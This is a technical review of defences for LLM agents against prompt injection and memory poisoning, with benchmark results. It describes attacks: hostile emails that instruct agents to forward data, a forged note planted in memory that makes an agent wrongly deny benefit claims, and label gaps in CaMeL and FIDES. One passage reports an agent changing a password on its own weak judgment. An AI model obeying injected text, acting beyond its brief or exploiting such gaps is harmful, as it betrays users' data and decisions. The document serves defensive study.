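Suppose the agent in the office example reads two emails, both sent to a project mailing list that includes the user and the manager. One is a trusted colleague's progress report, which is also the top message in the mailbox. The other is the attacker's email. If the readers of an email are its sender and its recipients, the context has the label

(T, {user, manager, colleague}) ⊔ (U, {user, manager, attacker}) = (U, {user, manager})

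The agent then proposes two calls. One sends the requested summary to the manager, and the other sends the top message to an outside address, as the attacker instructed.

| Proposed call | Decision from a trusted context? | Recipient allowed to read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the manager | No | Yes | Runs |
| Send the top message to the attacker | No | No | Refused |

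However the attacker words the instruction, the outside address fails because it isn't in the set of permitted readers.

The permitted-flow rule checks who may read the text but not whether it is true, so the hostile email may still distort the summary that goes to the manager. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter policy that also requires the message's contents to be trusted. Here it would block the honest summary too, since any summary of these emails is partly based on untrusted text. A milder option is to show the reader that the summary is labelled untrusted.

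Whether the agent can send the summary to the manager also depends on who received the hostile email. If the attacker had sent it only to the user, its readers would be {user, attacker} and the combined set would be {user}, so the policy would block the summary from going to the manager. Any stranger could therefore stop this task by emailing the user, unless the software kept that email out of the agent's context.

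### Hidden variables and a second model

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between the two. The controller stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

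FIDES adapts this design. It hides a piece of data only if adding it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planning model still has the parts of a tool result that are safe to read. It can handle the office task as follows:

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads email. The software stores the untrusted emails in a variable and returns the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks the second model to summarise the contents of that variable. The software stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
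3. The planning model proposes an email to the manager and gives the summary's variable name as the body.
4. The software replaces the name with the text and checks the call. The decision came from a context that contains only trusted material, so the email goes out.

The attacker's instruction now reaches only a model that can't send anything. The summary can go to the manager even when the hostile email was addressed only to the user, because meeting the trusted-action condition is enough.

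The second model can still follow the injected instruction when it writes the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes this two-model design formally and finds that an injection can't add a tool call but can corrupt an answer.

A corrupted answer can also leak data. Dongol allows the answer to depend on everything the second model receives, including secrets. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a stranger's email using private notes, and the second model receives both. The email could make the model copy the notes into the reply. Under the either-or rule that Costa and colleagues tested for email, the reply would still be sent, because the decision to send it came from the user's request and was therefore trusted. A developer could prevent this by requiring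 both a trusted decision and permitted flow, but the agent could not then share anything from the notes, even when the user wanted it to.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he warned that a single mistake that passed untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Limited answers

Sometimes the planning model needs information from a hidden variable to choose its next step. It can read the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted and restricts its later calls. FIDES can reduce the risk by letting the planning model read only a limited answer from the second model, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The software enforces the format while the second model generates its answer, so the second model can't return a sentence.

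A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Neither can contain an injected instruction. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

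1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides them in a variable.
2. The second model answers yes or no to the question of whether there is a meeting request.
3. The planning model reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable.

Strictly speaking, the calendar call fails the trusted-action rule, because a stranger's email influenced the decision. A developer has to choose to accept that one yes-or-no bit of untrusted input. An attacker could still cause a false yes and supply the details of a fake meeting, but couldn't make the agent forward a file.

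Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because someone examining a run afterwards can't tell whether an accepted yes or no was an intended exception or a real leak. They still consider the choice defensible, and note that Costa and colleagues left the exception switched off in their tests.

### Which tasks can avoid untrusted text

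Hidden variables work best when the agent can fix its steps before it reads anything. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each with a final reply, that solve task t when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂_d ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅

where the intersection covers every possible d. In words, at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. The office task qualifies, because the agent always reads the emails, has the second model summarise them and sends the result. The contents of the variables change, but the steps don't.

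A data-dependent task has no such sequence. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the agent can't know which tools to call until it reads the list. The meeting task is also data-dependent, but a yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between its two possible courses.

Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work.

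| Setting | Data-independent, no second model needed | Data-independent with a second model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

With a perfect planning model, FIDES should be able to complete every data-independent task under the tested policies. Data-dependent tasks are harder to protect because outside text legitimately influences what the agent does. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment or account change the user wanted. The labels don't show whether an instruction in the file is genuine or was added by an attacker.

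### Results on AgentDojo

To test security, Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The hostile text was written with knowledge of the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. A defence that prompts the model to discard unneeded tools at the start allowed 20, so hiding text without enforcing policies was no better than this much simpler measure. Without the checks, FIDES was vulnerable because the planning model could read a hidden variable and follow the instructions inside.

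With the policy checks on, no injection succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent, so the security came from the policies. The hidden variables are meant to let the agent finish more work under those policies.

These counts include a manual correction. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, and Costa and colleagues judged that none was a real injection. Across all the agents they tested, they excluded three kinds of case:

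- AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy blocked.
- The policy deliberately allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants.
- The attack changed only the wording of the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel.

The corrections are reasonable for a test of whether the policies hold, but a user who booked the recommended hotel might still consider the attack successful.

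The labels also gave FIDES an advantage a real system wouldn't have. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. For example, if one attack used the body of an email, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. This tests whether the policies work when the labels cover every place an attack can appear, but not how often developers would miss one.

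The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. "Checks only" is a basic agent with labels and policies but no hidden variables. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

| Model and agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
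| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| o1, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| o1, checks only | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the checks-only agent with GPT-4o, and about 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

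Travel was the exception. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks did not lower the basic agent's score. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, for example by confusing their names. With o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41.0% to 68.0%.

With the checks switched off, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 points of the basic agent. A capable model can therefore work with hidden variables fairly well, and most of the remaining loss comes from the policies. Some of that loss is intended, as with the banking files, but some is avoidable. In one messaging task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted and blocked the rest of its work.

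Newer models alone have not closed the gap. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* while developing Prudentia, a planner designed to need fewer human approvals. With GPT-5 and no approvals, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks and the checks-only agent completed 43.4%.

One of the successes in the original tests was accidental. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and therefore hidden, but the agent could read the dates and amounts. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without having its description checked. The policy allowed this because everything the planning model had read was trusted. A trusted context prevents hidden text from manipulating the model, but the model can still make a poor decision.

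### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns the series of tool calls that the agent actually ran. If the same calls were repeated on stored data with different secrets but the same public contents, the resulting public contents would have to match those of the original run, so an outsider would notice no difference.

The words "the same calls" still allow a leak, because the agent's choice of calls can depend on a secret. For example, an agent might send a customer one of two public documents depending on a confidential credit score. Neither document contains the score, but a customer who knows how the agent chooses learns something about it.

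Noninterference, a stronger property, would also prevent this kind of leak, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that tells people when its user is free to meet. Noninterference would forbid this because the reply depends on a private calendar, even though sharing the calendar is the assistant's purpose.

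Dongol proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and policy checks but never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak only if it reveals something that no message from the attacker could have obtained from the imaginary agent. By this standard, an injected request for the user's password reset code causes a leak, but one for the calendar does not, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information.

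Even experts find it hard to implement this kind of tracking correctly. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also combines labels with separate models. In their example, a variable starts as true, and the program changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, and CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can use it to decide whether to email an outsider.

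Garby and colleagues built an alternative that enforces its labels throughout the program, with a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a version of noninterference. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for FIDES relies on correct labels, so a wrong label can defeat it. If an attacker takes over a trusted colleague's email account, the hostile messages will arrive with a trusted label. A missing label can be just as harmful. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a web search tool, the policy check will therefore treat any web page it returns as trusted.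 Microsoft has asked developers whether untrusted would be a better default. That would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers added labels.

Some labels also have to be estimated. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely since. They suggest that a system might relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The guarantee would then depend on a detector that can be wrong, and they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors.

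Someone also has to write a suitable policy for each tool. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can leak data through the URLs it requests, so Microsoft suggests allowing a call only when all its arguments are public.

The tools must behave as described and pass labels on correctly, and every call must go through the check. Microsoft's experimental version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools, so calls to other tools lack this protection.

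FIDES also treats the user's messages as trusted. Willison points out that this assumption fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the conversation. Companies have exploited the same assumption with buttons that plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

Finally, FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, according to *MemLineage* (2026). If an agent saves a false claim from an untrusted email, the claim can return in the next session with no record of where it came from. *MemLineage* proposes attaching the labels to memory entries instead.

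## Controls on what memory stores and returns

A policy check on outward actions, such as sending email or moving money, can't stop an agent from storing something false in memory. The rules may also allow the action the agent later takes based on that memory. Suppose an agent may pay any known supplier up to $5,000, and a forged email leads it to replace a supplier's account number in memory with a thief's. The check will allow a payment to the thief if the amount is within the limit.

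*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need checks on both memory and actions. If only actions are checked, corrupted notes can bias every later decision, while a memory check alone doesn't prevent an unsafe action in the current session.

Software can control an agent's memory at three points. Before an entry is saved, the software can reject or edit it. Once the entry is stored, the software can record where it came from, keep it apart from other entries, or delete it. At retrieval, the software can withhold the entry, rank it lower, or limit what the agent may do with it.

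Dash and colleagues recommend setting narrow rules on what an agent may store, separating outside content from the user's own words, recording where each entry came from, and reviewing entries after the agent writes them. They tested none of these measures. Their main evidence is that OpenClaw, which saves less freely than HERMES, was harder to poison. Other researchers have tested versions of some of these measures.

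### One false note in a benefits agent

Hossain and colleagues first audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK. They checked each against six requirements, including a gate between planning and acting, limits on tools and validation of memory writes. No toolkit met any requirement by default. Of the 18 combinations of toolkit and requirement, developers could configure at least partial support for 10, and the other 8 had none. All three toolkits lacked memory validation, though the OpenAI SDK lacked it because it had no built-in memory to validate. The researchers checked whether mechanisms existed, not how well they worked, and later versions of the toolkits may differ.

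The researchers then tested a simulated LangChain agent that decided benefit claims from five regions. In the simple version, it had to approve claims from households of more than two people with an income below $40,000. At the eleventh of 40 claims, the researchers wrote one false policy note into its memory, an instruction to deny Region B applicants with incomes below $30,000. A second version used 80 claims and a policy with five conditions.

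| Model | Policy | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy after the false note | Targeted decisions corrupted | Corrupted with memory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Simple | 90.8% | 55.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Simple | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Simple | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five conditions | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five conditions | 92.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 16.7% |

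The study calls these five models "backends". They all used LangChain's memory, so the experiment doesn't compare different kinds of memory.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm because the attack affects few people. If the targeted group makes up a share s of all claims, and the attack causes errors in a share f of that group, accuracy falls by only

s × f

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly denied 75% of eligible Region B applicants, but its overall accuracy fell by only 7.5 percentage points. These figures are consistent with a group of eight eligible Region B applicants among the 80 claims, because six wrongful denials would lower accuracy by 7.5 points. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while its wrongful denial rate in Region B rose from 25.0% to 87.5%. Separate figures for each region would have exposed the problem, although a group of eight is too small to measure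 the rates precisely.

Hossain and colleagues tested two deterministic defences. The first checks each memory write as follows:

1. If the text comes from outside, the code rejects it if it matches known patterns for overriding a policy.
2. The code also rejects outside text that isn't in the required data format.
3. Whatever the source, the code rejects text that matches patterns for denying a group of people.
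4. The code stores anything that remains.

This check took an average of 0.016 milliseconds per write in the main tests. The remaining 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini may be ordinary error, because its rate of wrongful denials in Region B returned to the pre-attack level of 25.0%.

The second defence checks tool calls, allowing only listed tools and approved folders and limiting the number of calls. It blocked all 100 attempts to misuse tools, every one of which succeeded without it, and adds 0.129 milliseconds to each call. It would not have prevented the wrongful denials, because denying claims is part of the agent's job.

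One of the memory check's rules looks for the same kind of note that the attack used, so the check's results are less impressive than they seem. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a note could defeat the check's patterns. They also offer a proof that the two defences together prevent any single false write from causing a lasting policy violation, but the proof assumes the memory check rejects every hostile write.

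### Entries that become harmful later

Even a better check has to judge an entry before anyone knows how the agent will use it. *MemPoison* tests this limit with 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1:** a single entry is harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's main server.
- **Level 2:** several plausible entries mislead the agent only in combination. One mentions a second server, another says it is faster, and a third gives its address.
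- **Level 3:** an entry has no effect until a particular task arises, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end report.

The table gives the share of later responses that matched the attacker's goal, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
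| Filter for unusual entries before writing | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
| Language model as judge before writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Cleaning and checking before writing | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% |
| Ranking by source at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
| Consistency check, filter and ranking together | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

The consistency check shows why single entries can be hard to judge. It compares a proposed entry x with each trusted entry m already in memory and calculates

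r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

where a measures the overlap in wording, s indicates a conflict in details such as addresses, and u indicates language about a change, such as "replace". The code rejects x if its highest score exceeds 0.58. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, an entry with no overlap can score at most 0.55, so the check never rejects it. An entry about something new can therefore pass easily, while a genuine change of address may look like an attack.

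Ranking by source worked best at level 2, probably because the agent received only three entries per query. Pushing one fragment out of the top three can prevent the agent from retrieving the full combination. When the agent retrieved all the fragments together, they influenced its response in 83.6% of cases.

Most of these defences barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks, but those tests contained no new information for the agent to save, so they don't measure how often a defence would refuse a genuine update. For defences with adjustable thresholds, the target was to keep 85% of harmless entries, which would mean losing about 15%. In a separate test, a control that refused every write cut the attack's effect to 3.70%, but the agent then answered only 2.20% of questions that depended on a legitimate update.

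### Scoring entries before storage and at retrieval

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested their defence on legitimate changes as well as attacks. They used five memory designs and four models to build office assistants that read emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, about 98% of the hostile messages entered memory, and the attacks changed the agent's later behaviour about 60% of the time.

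Many of these messages contained no command. ChatGPT, used as an injection detector, caught 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite information.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each proposed entry. It offers three policies for saving. The loosest simply asks the model whether the entry will be useful. The middle policy asks for four scores from 0 to 1: how identifiable and trusted the origin is (o), how reliable the information is (r), how much the type of entry could direct the agent (t), and how useful the entry is (u). Code then calculates

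U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and stores the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V, the vulnerability score, is below 0.6.

The value of t is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. A false email address for a colleague therefore can't have a V above 0.1, whatever its source. Torres and colleagues use this attack to illustrate the danger, but their middle policy could reject it only for low usefulness or reliability. This may help explain why the policy still admitted 70% to 84% of attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

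Under the strictest policy, a model scores each entry against a seven-part checklist, which includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it can be verified. Code rejects entries with low scores, and a second model then checks for signs that an attacker manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the checklist poorly.

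AM-Sentry can also screen entries at retrieval. A model drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With the strictest policy and this screen, the average attack success rate was below 12% for each of the three stronger models and was 20% for Llama. An attack counted as successful here if it changed the agent's behaviour.

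To measure usefulness, Torres and colleagues gave the agents a simulated work week of 32 events, including rescheduled meetings, then tested their recall and use of tools. With the memory system A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the score for matching a reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. The score dropped more in some other combinations, especially with Llama, which blocked many legitimate memories.

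For a capable model, this is a good trade-off between security and usefulness. But the thresholds are the only deterministic part of AM-Sentry, and the scores come from a model that can be wrong. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

### Recording where an entry came from

A record of origin gives code something to check besides the text. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing this record to the model is enough, or whether code has to enforce rules based on it. Each of six models worked through 60 simulated office sessions and encountered 150 planted items in outside documents. An attack counted as successful if the agent later used a planted value for a payment or message, or carried out a planted instruction.

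| Model | No defence | Origin shown to the model | Origin enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Under enforcement, an entry from outside can't trigger a payment or message by itself. The user first sees the value and its source, and if they approve it, the value is treated as a trusted statement from them. The 5% for Llama came entirely from a simulated user who approved one false value in ten. Each genuine outside fact also required one exchange with the user. This happened in about 14% of requests when there was no attack.

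Four of the models needed little more than a visible label, but a developer can't assume the next model will behave the same way. The attacks were also simple and not adapted to the defence. The enforced rules don't depend on an attack's wording, so better attacks would mainly have to deceive the user.

Motwani also tested a form of the separation that Dash and colleagues recommend. Memory systems often merge entries about the same topic. A merged entry takes the lower trust level of its sources, so merging the user's own statement with an outside note makes the statement untrusted. When the software showed origins but allowed merging, Gemini asked in 80 of its 155 exchanges for details that the user had already supplied. With enforcement, the software kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, and no model had to ask for the same detail twice.

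The record also has to survive when a model rewrites an entry. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes using data the platform keeps, rather than the memory's wording, to decide what a memory may authorise.

### Finding and removing poisoned entries

A record of each memory entry's source lets software find the entries that came from a hostile document once someone identifies it, even if the agent has reworded them. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that contained a planted item. This removed all the planted items from memory when their sources were recorded. Without those records, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that had entered memory remained, depending on the model.

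The test didn't measure how much useful memory the retraction also deleted. Motwani's software recorded a document as the source of everything the agent wrote after reading it in a session, so retracting a hostile email could also delete a genuine fact the agent noted soon afterwards. More precise source records would reduce this loss, but they also have to cover the copies that a false entry can leave behind, as in the MemoryDojo tests.

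Deleting poisoned memory entries usually restores the agent's behaviour. In *MemPoison*, researchers deleted the entries they knew were poisoned and ran the search again, which corrected more than 90% of the corrupted responses. However, someone has to find the poisoned entries first, and deleting them can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

Dash and colleagues recommend checking new entries against what the agent is authorised to store and do. None of these experiments tested this check separately, although AM-Sentry's retrieval screen examines entries again when a query returns them.

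A reviewer also needs something to compare an entry with. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports a small qualitative test in which researchers altered entries in an agent's working memory. The agent often noticed a change made partway through a task, while the conversation history was still available, but it never recovered when they altered a fact it had stored before clearing the history. A link to the original document would give a reviewer another source to consult, if the document still exists.

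### Origin is not truth

A record of origin shows how information arrived but not whether it is correct. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested false statements that contained no instructions, such as a wrong number of music playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced accuracy on LongMemEval, a standard memory test, from 85.0% to 30.0%. A four-stage filter that could detect many injections accepted all 360 false entries.

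Karunanidhi then tested a system that ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the query and the trust given to their source. With the default settings, higher trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false entries were worded like the expected questions, which raised their similarity by about 0.32, so the ranking gave no measurable protection.

Raising the weight on trust solved that problem but created another. The penalty for an untrusted source became 0.245, when even perfect similarity could add only 0.45 to the score. The penalty was therefore equivalent to a similarity gap of

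0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54

which is enough to exclude most untrusted entries, true or false. On a set where most untrusted entries were harmless, the stronger weight raised accuracy under attack from 31.67% to 70.00%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.17%. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places in the search results by source instead of lowering scores, but has not built this.

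A trusted label can be wrong too. Motwani's simulated user always supplied the correct value when asked, but a real user might copy an account number from the same forged email the agent had read. The software would then store the attacker's number as the user's own statement.

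## What deterministic checks cost and what they let through

A rule that blocks an attack also blocks any legitimate action that the code can't distinguish from the attack, such as a payment that a colleague requested by email. Kolluri and colleagues report that such rules have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) cite losses of 3 to 32 percentage points for CaMeL, depending on the model.

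How much useful work is lost depends on how well the rules fit the tasks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker whose rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. In one test, the rules let agents read a customer's records but change nothing. The success rate of direct injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, were unaffected. In a separate test with rules written for each customer-service domain, agents completed 70.9% of tasks with the checker and 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

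Detectors can reduce task completion just as much. In a test reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of harmless tasks without the injection classifier PIGuard and 54.4% with it. The paper also describes an adaptive attack that still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is unfair to deterministic checks to compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that acts without permission, as is usually done. In practice, many unprotected agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files without approval but asks the user to approve most other actions. Policy checks could make many of those requests unnecessary.

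To measure this, let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need a person's approval. For an agent with policy checks, these are the calls that fail a check. For a basic agent, they are all its consequential calls. If the agent attempts n tasks and τᵢ is its run on task i, then

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the last. Its human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is 5. Its task completion rate (TCR) is 25% with no approvals (TCR@0), 50% with at most one approval per task (TCR@1), and 75% with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞).

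HITL load excludes failed tasks, so it can make a weak agent look good and has to be read alongside the task completion rate. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals and the basic agent 59.4, but even with unlimited approvals FIDES completed only 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

### Planning around the rules

FIDES doesn't tell its planning model which policies the software will enforce, so the model may read untrusted text unnecessarily and lose access to the tools it needs. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the model the policies and the current labels. Before the model reads a hidden variable, it has to give a reason for reading it and list the tool calls it is likely to make afterwards.

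Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, and it relabels the data as trusted if the user agrees. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate calls. Endorsing the email first replaces those ten approvals with one decision.

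Endorsement is unnecessary when no consequential action will follow. In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. Prudentia read the untrusted text without asking for endorsement, since it only had to report what it found.

The table gives average results on AgentDojo. "Checks only" again means labels and policy checks without hidden variables.

| Model and agent | Completed, no approvals (TCR@0) | Completed, unlimited approvals (TCR@∞) | Approvals on completed tasks (HITL load) |
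|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, checks only | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini, Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues emphasise their results for two smaller reasoning models. Without approvals, Prudentia completed 9 percentage points more tasks than FIDES with o3-mini, and with o4-mini it needed 1.9 times fewer approvals. The gains were larger with GPT-5, where Prudentia completed about as many tasks without approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. But the design needs a capable planner. With GPT-4o and no approvals, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

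Prudentia also needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. With every model, it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. No attack on Prudentia succeeded, while attacks diverted the basic agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text to choose its next step. FIDES does about as well on such tasks.

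Prudentia's extra planning makes it more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, it averaged 3.9 to 6.3 cents per AgentDojo task, depending on the setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the checks-only agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

### Approval fatigue

These comparisons assume that a person approves every legitimate call and rejects every harmful one, but users get tired of approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

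The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

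The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. That reviewer is a detector, so it can be wrong too. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), replacing people with a model is often the only alternative to repeated prompts that commercial agents offer, and users may have little control over it.

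A restricted environment can also reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent can act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code, but notes that this is safe only if the environment is configured correctly.

Standing permission rules can reduce the number of prompts users see but let more excessive actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed each action individually, and another set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The group with standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead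 of 18, but blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the other group.

Most of these failures came from people's answers to the prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions those rules asked them about. The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Some of the standing-rules group joined later and weren't randomly assigned, and a session of about 11 minutes can't measure fatigue over weeks of use.

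Poorly designed approval prompts make careful review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

Better information can help people reject unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people seeing each kind. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they also saw its exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log. The rate was 24.2% when the prompt stated the action's consequences and linked them to the same evidence. The difference between 32.5%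 and 24.2% could be due to chance, so the benefit of reorganising the log and instructions is less clear than the benefit of adding them. The more informative prompts also took about twice as long to answer, which would be a burden for someone facing dozens a day.

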